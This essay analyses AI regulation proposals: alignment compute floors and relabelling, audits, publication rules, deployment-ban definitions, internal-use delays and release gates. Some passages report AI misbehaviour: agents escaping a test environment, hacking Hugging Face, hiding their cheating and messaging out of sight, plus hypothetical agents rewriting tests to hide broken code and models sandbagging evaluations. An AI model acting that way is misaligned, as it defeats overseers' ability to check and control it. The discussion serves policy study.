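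The same rate of relabelling would weaken a spending floor more than it appears to. Suppose Larkfield already does 5,000 chips' worth of real alignment work and reports 10,000 to meet a 10 percent floor. If 24.2 percent of the reported figure is other work relabelled as alignment, the real amount is 7,580. The floor required 5,000 more chips' worth of alignment work, but Larkfield added only 2,580, avoiding nearly half of the required increase.

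The Chinese programme still produced some real research, and its design limited the waste. In the researchers' simulations, a threshold worked better than a tax credit when relabelling was common. A company gains from every yuan it relabels under a credit, but gains nothing by relabelling more once it has passed a threshold. A spending floor has the same advantage.

US health insurance is a closer parallel because its spending rule is compulsory. Since 2011, insurers have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums from individuals and small employers, and 85 percent of premiums from large employers, on medical care and quality improvement. The calculation leaves out certain taxes and fees. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers, so one that collects $100 million from individuals and spends $77 million on care and quality improvement owes $3 million. Insurers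 refunded about $1.1 billion for the first year.

Spending on care is fairly easy to identify, but "quality improvement" can be stretched to cover many costs, so regulators have repeatedly revised the rules for it. For a time they let insurers claim a flat 0.8 percent of premiums as quality improvement without tracking what they spent. In 2022, after finding that some insurers had included overheads such as office upkeep and marketing, they specified that only costs directly related to improving care could count.

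*Regulating Markups in US Health Insurance* (Cicala, Lieber and Marone, 2019) examines how insurers complied. Medical claims rose almost one for one with how far an insurer had been below the minimum. The increase was 7 percent in the individual market and 2 percent in the group market, and premiums did not change. So the rule moved money into the required category. But higher claims can mean more treatment or higher prices for the same treatment, and both count toward the minimum.

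Alignment spending would be harder to check than either of these. An auditor can check an insurer's bill with the hospital that sent it, but when Larkfield's safety team uses Larkfield's chips, no outside party has a record. AI companies also have far more spending that could pass for alignment work. A Chinese manufacturer had to relabel office costs as research, while a frontier developer could relabel some of its large body of capability research, which uses the same chips and staff as alignment research and often the same code.

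Chen and colleagues could detect relabelling because thousands of companies left a pattern around the thresholds. Five or ten frontier developers would leave no reliable statistical pattern, but a regulator could afford to put auditors inside every one of them.

### Definitions, auditors and whistleblowers

The rule first needs a fixed definition, because without one neither an auditor nor an employee can say that a company has broken it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set out three tests for a definition of capability work: restricting the work it covers should slow AI progress substantially, the restriction should still do so after companies have reframed their projects to escape it, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to apply the definition. They point out that counting everything an AI company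 does as capability work would pass all three tests, but would leave no room for safety research.

As a compromise, they accept that some harmless work will be wrongly counted as capability research, which they consider much better than letting real capability research go uncounted. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, draw a similar line, counting any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety.

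Under that rule, Larkfield's human feedback project and its experiment-running agent both count as capability research, and its alignment total falls to 1,000 chips. Larkfield has a commercial reason to do the human feedback training even if it doesn't count, because customers already pay for an assistant that follows instructions. The reason for a spending floor is that customers won't pay for some alignment work, and a strict definition directs the required compute to that work. The percentage has to suit the definition, because a 10 percent floor that excludes mixed work requires far more of Larkfield than one that includes it.

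According to Lifland and colleagues, California's SB 27 would also cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research. The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Somebody would still have to recognise capability research, but a company would gain nothing by inventing alignment projects. To evade the cap, it would have to disguise capability work, which it could do by labelling it customer service or product development.

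Besides a definition, enforcement needs records that an auditor can check. Dean and Larsen propose that each company log every job on its chips, recording the owner, the type and number of chips, the time, and the code and data. The company would classify the jobs using both AI and human reviewers and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, chosen at random with probability proportional to the compute they use.

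Random sampling works well against large-scale relabelling. If 10 percent of the compute in that category is actually capability research, a sample of 30 will include at least one such project 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the figure is 2 percent, the chance is 45 percent, though it rises over a year of reports. But these are the chances of drawing a relabelled project, and the auditor still has to recognise it. If auditors recognise only half of the misleading descriptions, the chance of catching a company that relabels 10 percent falls to 79 percent in each report. If they consistently misunderstand one kind of project, drawing more examples of it won't help.

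Dean and Larsen do not think the basic version would work if companies were under pressure to cheat. They argue that with further measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, it is more than the 4 percent that goes to non-capability research in their example of a developer today. With an error that large, a company could do no safety research and still appear to meet a 5 percent floor, but the error would matter much less under a 25 percent floor.

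Auditors need to see more than the logs, and the AI Futures Project wants them to have roughly the access of a privileged employee, so that they can read code, follow internal discussions and ask researchers what a project is for. Lifland (2026) explains in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that auditors must also check the company's total compute, because the simplest way around almost any limit on AI research is to do the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

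Access of this depth is already possible when a company agrees to it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR accepts no payment for such work. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. An auditor judging the purpose of thousands of projects should expect at least as much ambiguity as METR found in measuring the pace of research.

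Human auditors also could not read everything. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and that people review about 50 of them. Compute auditors would similarly need AI to do most of the reading. The AI Futures Project says this would help protect trade secrets, because a company can wipe an AI auditor's memory when the audit ends.

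Employees can report some of what logs miss. An engineer may know that managers renamed a project the week before a report was due, or that an alignment team's chips run another team's experiments every night. The AI Futures Project suggests that interviews with employees and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to verify how a company uses its compute, if the penalties are harsh enough.

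Whistleblowers seem more likely to expose outright lies than relabelling. To report a false total for customer service, several people would have to record something they knew was untrue. The researcher training Larkfield's assistant from human feedback has no lie to report, because the work does make the model safer and the company's lawyers have a memo to that effect. A stricter definition makes whistleblowers more useful because employees can tell when a classification is wrong.

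### Publishing the work

The AI Futures Project's proposal would avoid most of these judgments by counting compute towards the floor only if the company publishes the results and, by default, the code. An auditor then checks whether the work is public, which is much easier than judging whether it is safety research. A company that spent its alignment compute on capability research would pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors.

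The incentive is weaker than this suggests. Suppose Larkfield has to use 1,000 chips on work that counts, and can choose between a capability project worth $30 million to it in secret and a safety project worth $4 million. Without a publication rule, it will try to pass off the capability project as safety research. If it has to publish the work, rivals copy the method and the capability project's value to Larkfield drops to, say, $6 million. That is still more than $4 million, so Larkfield prefers the capability project anyway. The cost of the chips doesn't affect the choice because the law requires Larkfield to use them either way. Publication changes Larkfield's decision only if it makes the capability project worth less to Larkfield than real safety work.

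It should do so for discoveries that are valuable mainly because rivals lack them, such as a better training method. But a technique that makes Larkfield's own chips more efficient may be worth having even after everyone else has it, so auditors would still have to look for obvious abuses. Outside researchers who read the published work would help them.

Publication also lets other companies use what a developer learns about safety, which is a benefit even if no violations are found. Developers underinvest in safety partly because other companies share these gains, but the spending floor makes each developer contribute anyway.

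The main drawback of requiring experiments to be public is that they may be less relevant to a company's newest systems. Suppose Larkfield wants to know why its newest coding agent conceals mistakes. The most informative experiment uses that agent, its training code and its training data, all of which Larkfield wants to keep secret. If the experiment must be public, Larkfield can run it on an older model or on an open-weight model that anyone can download. The work will be genuine and easy to audit, but its conclusions may not apply to the new agent.

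Anthropic's treatment of METR's assessment shows how strong this pressure could be. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". A publication rule would require companies to release the same kind of information routinely. Publishing some safety work also carries other risks. A detailed account of how a company monitors its AI agents could help an attacker avoid the monitor, or could end up in the training data of later models.

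The AI Futures Project recognises the trade-off and proposes exceptions. For instance, a company could withhold code that would reveal a model's architecture, and its safety researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure the company published any capability progress.

Exceptions bring back some of the judgment that publication was supposed to remove, because an auditor must decide whether a redacted passage contains a capability advance. But the auditor has to separate capability from safety only in a few passages, not across a company's entire research. A regulator could also require companies to do a certain share of the counted work on their most capable current models and allow more redaction for that share. This would protect the most relevant research but require more auditing.

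The AI Futures Project describes a second way to keep the work secret, which it considers competitive with its first choice. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety research and estimate how much the company would gain by using any capability insights from it. The government would then adjust the floor based on those gains. This would let companies study their newest systems freely, but auditors would have to estimate the commercial value of research that nobody had yet applied.

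Publication also gives capability advances to foreign developers. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project would limit the publication requirement to safety research when one country acts alone, and would extend it to all of companies' AI research only under an international agreement.

Outsiders could use the published work to compare companies, but simple counts mislead. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to help sort companies' published research. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its alignment posts on a separate website, which the count appeared to have missed.

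### Spending and results

Even if every audit succeeds and Larkfield moves 5,000 chips to alignment, the research may still fail. Nobody knows which lines of work will make future models safe, and the people best able to judge may already be working on the most promising ones. A company that wants only to comply could also rerun its existing safety tests thousands of times. This would count as alignment work under any sensible definition, and the company could publish the results in full, but the tests might produce no new knowledge.

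This is a serious objection to a spending floor, but it is weaker when the compute comes from capability research. If Larkfield moves the 5,000 chips from that research to alignment work that produces nothing, its next model still arrives later, and everyone has more time to prepare for it. If Larkfield only relabels capability research as alignment, there is neither more alignment work nor more time. Preventing relabelling is therefore worthwhile even for a government that expects little from alignment research. If the chips were serving customers instead, moving them doesn't delay the next model, and the case for the spending floor depends entirely on what the alignment work produces.

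A government could try to reward results directly. Suppose Larkfield's coding agent rewrites tests to hide broken code in 8 percent of trials, and the law requires a rate below 2 percent. The measured rate could fall below 2 percent because Larkfield trained the agent to stop hiding broken code, or because the agent learned to cheat in ways the trials don't detect.

A company could also raise its score on many general safety benchmarks simply by building a bigger model. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models and found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability and with training compute. Alignment has no measure comparable to productivity, which can be calculated from a company's accounts. Chen and colleagues could therefore estimate the effect of Chinese companies' real research, finding that doubling it raised productivity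 by about 9 percent.

Retrospective expert review would be slower but harder to game. Two or three years after projects ended, a panel could take a random sample and ask whether other researchers had used the results and whether the company had changed a model because of them. Projects that merely repeated old tests would do badly, and the regulator could then stop counting that kind of work toward the requirement. However, AI is changing so fast that a review of research from 2026 might come too late to be much use.

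The AI Futures Project would ultimately prefer to limit each company's risk and let the company decide how to stay within the limit. Companies would then get no credit for spending that made nothing safer. But the group admits that a limit on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to do long-run alignment research. A required spending minimum could fund that research, but its results are also the hardest for an auditor to judge.

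## Defining which AI systems may not be deployed

A deployment restriction also needs to define which systems it covers, and mistakes in that definition can do more harm than mistakes in a spending rule. If an auditor miscounts some of Larkfield's alignment work, Larkfield does less of it than the law intended. A badly defined ban can take a harmless product off the market or leave a dangerous one on it. Legislators have defined restricted systems by their use, training compute, capabilities, and the size of their developer.

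### Bans on particular uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. As adopted, it bans eight practices, including predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime, indiscriminately scraping images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school. Several of the bans have exceptions. For instance, police may use live facial recognition in public to look for a kidnapping victim if national law allows it, normally after a judge or an independent authority has approved.

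Inspectors can rarely tell from the software alone whether anyone has broken Article 5 of the EU AI Act. A call centre may not use AI to detect anger in its workers' voices, but the European Commission's guidelines let it use the same software on its customers' voices. An inspector therefore has to find out whose voices the system analyses. Enforcing the ban on manipulative systems takes more evidence, because the regulator must show that a system distorted people's behaviour and caused, or was reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

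Illinois banned a single use of AI, providing therapy, in August 2025. Nobody may offer therapy to the public there, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy. The state can detect many violations from advertising alone, since an app marketed as a treatment for depression is almost certainly illegal if its maker employs no therapist.

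But an app can call itself a wellness companion and hold much the same conversations as a therapy app. Many people also use general chatbots for therapy, even if those chatbots never advertise it. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Ash, an app built for therapy, told people in Illinois that the law had banned apps like it but had not regulated the chatbots that legislators were worried about. People who can't find or afford a therapist may also lose something that would have helped them.

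Use-based rules can cover far more than anyone intended. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions affecting access to jobs, credit and other services. It also counted the small choices leading up to a decision as decisions. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to assess the algorithm that chose who saw the ad.

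The larger problem with frontier models is that a model may be dangerous without having a forbidden use. A model may learn to deceive people during training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its users have little ability to detect this tendency and may be among its victims. Restricting how they may use the model would not help them.

### Training compute

A compute threshold applies to a model regardless of how it is used. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Neither law bans models above its threshold, but the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial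 Intelligence had its staff and rules in place (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

An enforcer can estimate training compute from chip records. If each of Larkfield's 100,000 chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they perform 10²⁵ operations in about three days and 10²⁶ in 29 days. For an open-weight model of standard design, an outsider can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. Anyone can count the parameters, but the size of the training data usually comes from the developer.

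No research has found that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, chose the number to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. A rough proxy like this can work for a while, but it becomes less accurate as developers learn to train equally able models with less compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute language models need to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months.

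Suppose that a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations is just dangerous enough to ban. If the halving continues, the compute needed to match it after *t* months is

10²⁶ × 2^(−*t*/8)

which is 5 × 10²⁵ after eight months and less than 10²⁵ after 27. By then an equally dangerous model would escape even the lower of the two thresholds.

The regulator could lower the threshold at the same rate, but the threshold would then cover more and more harmless models. At $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ operations on chips like Larkfield's cost about $139 million. After four years of halving, the threshold would be about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would cost $2.2 million even if chips had become no cheaper. Many universities and small companies could afford that, and most of them would train less efficiently than the best developers, so their models would exceed the threshold without being nearly as capable.

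A fixed compute threshold also covers more ordinary developers over time, because they follow frontier developers in using more compute. SB 1047's drafters tried to limit this by covering only models that also cost at least $100 million to train, but that would have exempted cheaper models even if they were dangerous.

Training compute is also becoming a worse guide to what a model can do. OpenAI's o1 gave better answers when it had more time to think about each question, and that thinking happens after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that o3-mini, a small model, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1's release, and that a developer can have dozens or hundreds of small models work together. They also describe a developer that uses a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then uses less compute to train a new model with that design. A law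 would have to specify whether it covered the new model.

Legislators can write some flexibility into a threshold. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, starts at 10²⁶ and lets the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to Congress's approval, according to the bill-summary website Congress Docket. The European approach is faster, but it requires regulators to judge what a model can do, which the threshold was meant to avoid.

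### Developer size

Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating large developers. Their sample text covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. SB 53 uses a revenue test for its heavier duties, which apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

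Company accounts are easier to check than a model's abilities, and a list of large developers changes slowly. But a revenue test misses a company that has raised a lot of money and sells nothing. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A spending test would probably catch such a company but miss a start-up that cheaply copies what a large developer has built.

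A developer's size is a suitable basis for rules about how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a powerful AI agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them. Neither might look alarming alone, but together they could be dangerous, and a regulator responsible for the whole company can consider both. Size can't be the only test in a deployment ban, however, because the ban would then cover everything a large developer makes, so the law still has to say which of its systems may not be deployed.

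### Capability

A ban on dangerous capabilities comes closest to targeting what legislators want to prevent. In their September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. They also included AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

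The word "match" set a low threshold. OpenAI released its Astra model the day Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI with roughly human abilities.

The version introduced three weeks later sets a higher threshold. According to Stan, a system has to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. Whether a system qualifies still depends on which humans and which tasks the regulator chooses. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 80 of 100 test tasks, the average professional on 55 and the best expert on 12. It is superintelligent, and therefore illegal, if the regulator compares it with average adults or professionals, but not if the regulator compares it with the best experts.

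The bill would also ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) quotes the first, a capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists others, including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. If superintelligence is too dangerous to build even once, it makes sense to ban what leads to it, because a regulator that waited for proof would act too late.

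Reason objects that the list would outlaw AI that people already use. The sponsors said when introducing the bill that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are listed traits. The bill would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one listed trait, whether inside or outside a company, so current frontier models would be illegal if the sponsors' description is accurate.

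This objection is hard to answer from the bill's text. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. But a model that can bluff at poker has some capacity to deceive humans. A court might read the list more narrowly, because each trait must be one that could lead to superintelligence. However, a developer facing up to 20 years in prison would not want to depend on that reading.

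Reason also objects that the bill would punish people for what a system could do rather than for harm it had done. This argument is weaker, because laws against possessing explosives or weapons-grade uranium without a licence work the same way, and few people think the police should wait until someone is harmed. However, a laboratory can identify those substances, while the traits in the bill are matters of degree.

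The drafters could fix part of this by setting minimum levels. "Greatly accelerate", for example, could mean that a research team finishes projects in half the time it would need without the model. This would still be difficult to measure. METR attributed most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of improvement to the use of AI in research, and Reason considers it debatable whether even that would count as great acceleration.

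Capability definitions also give developers a reason not to test their models. If discovering that a model can speed up AI research makes the model illegal, Larkfield is better off not running the test. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn of this incentive and add that a model's capabilities are hardest to judge during training, when dangerous ones are likely to appear. A capability ban therefore needs to require developers to test their models, or it needs a regulator that can run its own tests.

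### The sponsors' case and a narrower ban

The sponsors base their case largely on what AI companies have said and done. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sen. Sanders' office points out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or delay development if their models outgrew their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The bill would make such promises binding. Casar told Roll Call and other outlets that letting companies act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

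Some people inside the companies agree. Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who believes the present path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares the worry and sees arguments for a temporary pause, perhaps lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a permanent ban by one country acting alone.

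In November Casar suggested starting with a smaller "skinny bill" banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Casar called it an important priority for the new Congress and thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how such a ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, but Reason found that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it.

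A definition could cover different degrees of automation in AI research. Larkfield's engineers might use AI to write training code, which they then check. AI agents might run experiments that researchers have chosen. Or the agents might choose the experiments, run them and change the next model without asking anyone. A ban on all three would force every frontier developer to reorganise its research. A ban on only the third would be easier to pass, but Larkfield could comply by paying someone to click "approve" on each change. The law would therefore also have to say how much a person must understand before approving a change.

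### Five systems and four definitions

Suppose a country used each kind of definition as the basis for a ban, and its regulator had to deal with five systems.

- Larkfield's public chatbot took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train.
- A start-up trained a small model on the chatbot's answers, which is called distillation. It used only 2 × 10²⁴ operations, and the model writes code nearly as well as the chatbot.
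- A foreign company that spends $600 million a year on AI research has released an open-weight model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations.
- Larkfield has an unreleased model, trained with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, that designs and runs experiments for its capability researchers.
- A ten-person company sells a therapy app with no therapist. It runs on a model trained with 10²³ operations.

Larkfield spends well over $1 billion a year on research. The table shows which systems each definition would cover. It does not yet account for whether the developer has released them.

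| System | Use: Article 5 or the Illinois law | Training compute | Size: over $1 billion a year on AI research | Capability: automates or greatly accelerates AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier chatbot | Only if someone puts it to a banned use | Covered at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Covered | Probably covered |
| Small distilled model | Only if someone puts it to a banned use | Not covered | Not covered | Possibly covered |
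| Foreign open-weight model | Only if someone puts it to a banned use | Covered at 10²⁵ only | Not covered | Possibly covered |
| Unreleased research model | Not covered | Covered at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ | Covered | Covered |
| Therapy app | Covered in Illinois | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The distilled model is the hardest case. It may be able to do much of what the chatbot does, but only the capability definition might cover it, and the regulator would have to test the model to find out. A law could add the chatbot's training compute to the small model's, for a total of just over 3 × 10²⁶. But this rule would also ban many harmless small models that have learned partly from chatbot answers.

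Combining definitions helps only if legislators choose the combination carefully. SB 53's heavier duties and the compute cap in SB 27 both apply only to large developers of large models. This exempts the therapy company and most universities, but also the start-up and the foreign developer. A law that banned any system meeting even one definition would cover all five systems, along with thousands that nobody is worried about.

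Compute and size are better criteria for deciding which systems a regulator should examine than for deciding which to ban. The regulator could ban only the systems it finds to have specified capabilities, and leave therapy apps to a separate law on therapy. It would also need the power to examine a small model when there was evidence that the model was unusually capable.

### Models that never leave the company

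The table changes if the ban applies only on release, because it then does not cover Larkfield's research model under any definition. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has this gap. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development work on a system or model before it reaches the market.

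An incident made public in July 2026 showed that a model can harm outsiders without being released. During a safety exercise at OpenAI, more than a thousand AI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, looking for answers to help them complete their assignment. Axios reports that the agents also tried to hide their cheating. According to Sanders' office, they sent each other tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident. A law governing release would not have applied, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

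The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule for one kind of internal use. Developers could use a model to help with AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. Like SB 27's waiting period, the rule would not stop sales. If Larkfield finished training a model in March, its capability researchers could not use it until December.

The delay would have the largest effect when AI is improving fastest. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every year, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 59 percent as long as the newest model can. If the length doubles every three months, the figure is 12.5 percent. The AI Futures Project argues that people who doubt AI will improve rapidly might therefore accept the rule, since they would expect the delay to have little effect. The rule would also let the public see new capabilities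 before developers used them for research, and delay when AI could sabotage that research or pass its own goals to the next model.

To enforce the rule, auditors would have to know when each model finished training and what staff and AI agents were using it for. Dates are easier to check than capabilities, but "finished" needs a definition. Suppose that in November Larkfield trains its March model a little more to correct a fault. If the nine-month wait restarts, Larkfield can't use the model in research until August, so it has a reason to leave the fault uncorrected. If the wait doesn't restart, Larkfield can keep improving an old model indefinitely. Larkfield could also make an old model more capable without changing its weights, by giving it better tools or more computing time per task.

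The rule would also bar researchers from using some harmless models. A small new code-completion model may be much weaker than a chatbot from the year before, yet researchers could use only the chatbot. The AI Futures Project mentions capping the measured capability of models used in research instead, which would avoid this problem. But a developer could then train a model to do badly on the tests, and auditors would have to look for signs of that.

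Larkfield could also get around a nine-month rule by hiring a contractor to buy access to the new model as an ordinary customer, use it to run experiments or produce training data, and sell Larkfield the results. The AI Futures Project suggests banning companies from buying AI-generated data from outside, as part of its separate proposal to reserve compute for customers. A nine-month rule would need a similar ban that also covers experimental results.

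Even a strictly enforced nine-month rule would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because it happened during a safety exercise. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, and SB 27 has similar exemptions. Developers need these exemptions because they can't find a new model's faults without running it. A law that allows such tests also has to set standards for containing the model during testing.

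## Testing a system and deciding whether it may be released

A release gate stops a developer from releasing a model until certain conditions are met, which usually include tests by someone other than the developer. China has such a gate for public AI services that could sway opinion. The United States has no compulsory federal gate, but politicians and AI companies have proposed several.

### The steps of a release gate

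Suppose Larkfield wants to release its new model to customers in June. It would notify the regulator in advance and give testers access to the model. The testers would try to make the model do dangerous things, check whether its safeguards held, and write a report. Someone would then decide whether Larkfield could release the model, perhaps with conditions, and the losing side could appeal.

A weakness at any step can make the others useless. If Larkfield gives two weeks' notice of a release and proper tests take six, the regulator has to delay the release or decide without most of the results. Testers' access can range from an ordinary customer account to a copy of the weights. Testers who see only the finished product, with its filters on, can't tell what a thief could do with stolen weights.

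A decision also applies only to the model the testers saw. Larkfield might improve the model a week later or connect it to new tools, so the law has to define which changes require another test. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) suggests a rule of this kind for safety documents, under which a developer would publish a new one when a model was materially more capable than any it had deployed, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model.

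Whether a company can sell its model during an appeal may matter more than who wins the appeal, because frontier models go out of date within months. If an appeal takes half a year, a company kept off the market gains little by winning, and a regulator's win prevents very little if sales continued in the meantime.

### Who tests and who decides

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, gives testers the deepest access of the American proposals. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and by June 2026 it had not reached a floor debate, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy a model's code, training data and weights on request. The Department of Energy would run classified tests, including attacks by experts as skilled as real adversaries, and send the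 developer a formal report. A developer that refused to take part could not release the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

But S. 2938 sets no standard that a model must meet before release. If the report found that Larkfield's model could help someone design a pathogen, Larkfield could still release it the next day, because the company's only duties are to take part and to hand over what the department requests. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests and creates no appeal, so a hostile secretary might be able to delay a release by repeatedly requesting more material.

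The bill's main purpose is to gather evidence. The secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, which could include licensing. That system would need better definitions than those in S. 2938. The bill's tests would measure the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include any case where a system "behaves contrary to its instruction". A customer-service bot that forgot an instruction to answer in English would count as an incident, so every model would fail if the pass mark were based on this definition.

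The Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated as a discussion draft in June 2026, would rely on private auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework so far but opposes the draft as written because it would override too many state laws. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would license the auditors and set minimum standards for their work. CAISI could penalise a developer that hired no auditor or withheld records, but Bullock finds it unclear what would happen if an auditor judged a developer's safeguards inadequate. Trahan's office has signalled that it may fix this. Obernolte and Trahan introduced a version of the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

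Anthropic's June framework is more specific about consequences. Developers would test their own models for four kinds of danger: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and engage an independent evaluator to review it. A government agency could act if a developer failed to publish the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the problem. In extreme cases, the agency could also restrict models already in use.

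One optional safeguard in that framework would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If government scientists discovered a danger that a qualified evaluator had missed, the agency could not act until the evaluator or the company agreed with them. This would protect developers from an agency that invents dangers, but it would make the evaluator's judgment nearly final.

OpenAI's request is more general. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress in September for common tests and independent assessments of the most capable models, but did not specify who could stop a release. The post also describes a compulsory alignment evaluation that OpenAI introduced for its Astra model. This is the company's own rule, although The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* presents such evaluations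 as something OpenAI wants Congress to require. The evaluation takes place before OpenAI uses a model more widely inside the company, which is earlier than a check before public release, but OpenAI judges the results itself.

The Next Web objects that large developers already do everything OpenAI is asking for, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. This would be a strong objection to rules for the whole industry, but Lehane would apply the rules only to the handful of well-funded companies with the most capable models.

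Anthropic's second proposal became public in October, when *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that the bill would let only a federal court block a model, at the request of the Department of Commerce. The department would have to show that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department.

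| Proposal | Who tests | Who could stop a release | Grounds for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Nobody, if the developer takes part | Developer refuses to take part or withholds material |
| Great American AI Act | Federally licensed auditors | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's June framework | The developer, then an independent evaluator | An agency, directly or through a court | One of four listed violations |
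| OpenAI's September post | Independent assessors | Left open | Left open |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce | A federal court | An imminent catastrophic risk |

None of these proposals clearly requires a developer to wait for official approval. Bullock reports that senior officials have considered an approval requirement modelled on the one for new drugs. For now, the government has a voluntary testing programme for cyber capabilities, led by the National Security Agency, and whatever powers it can adapt from older laws.

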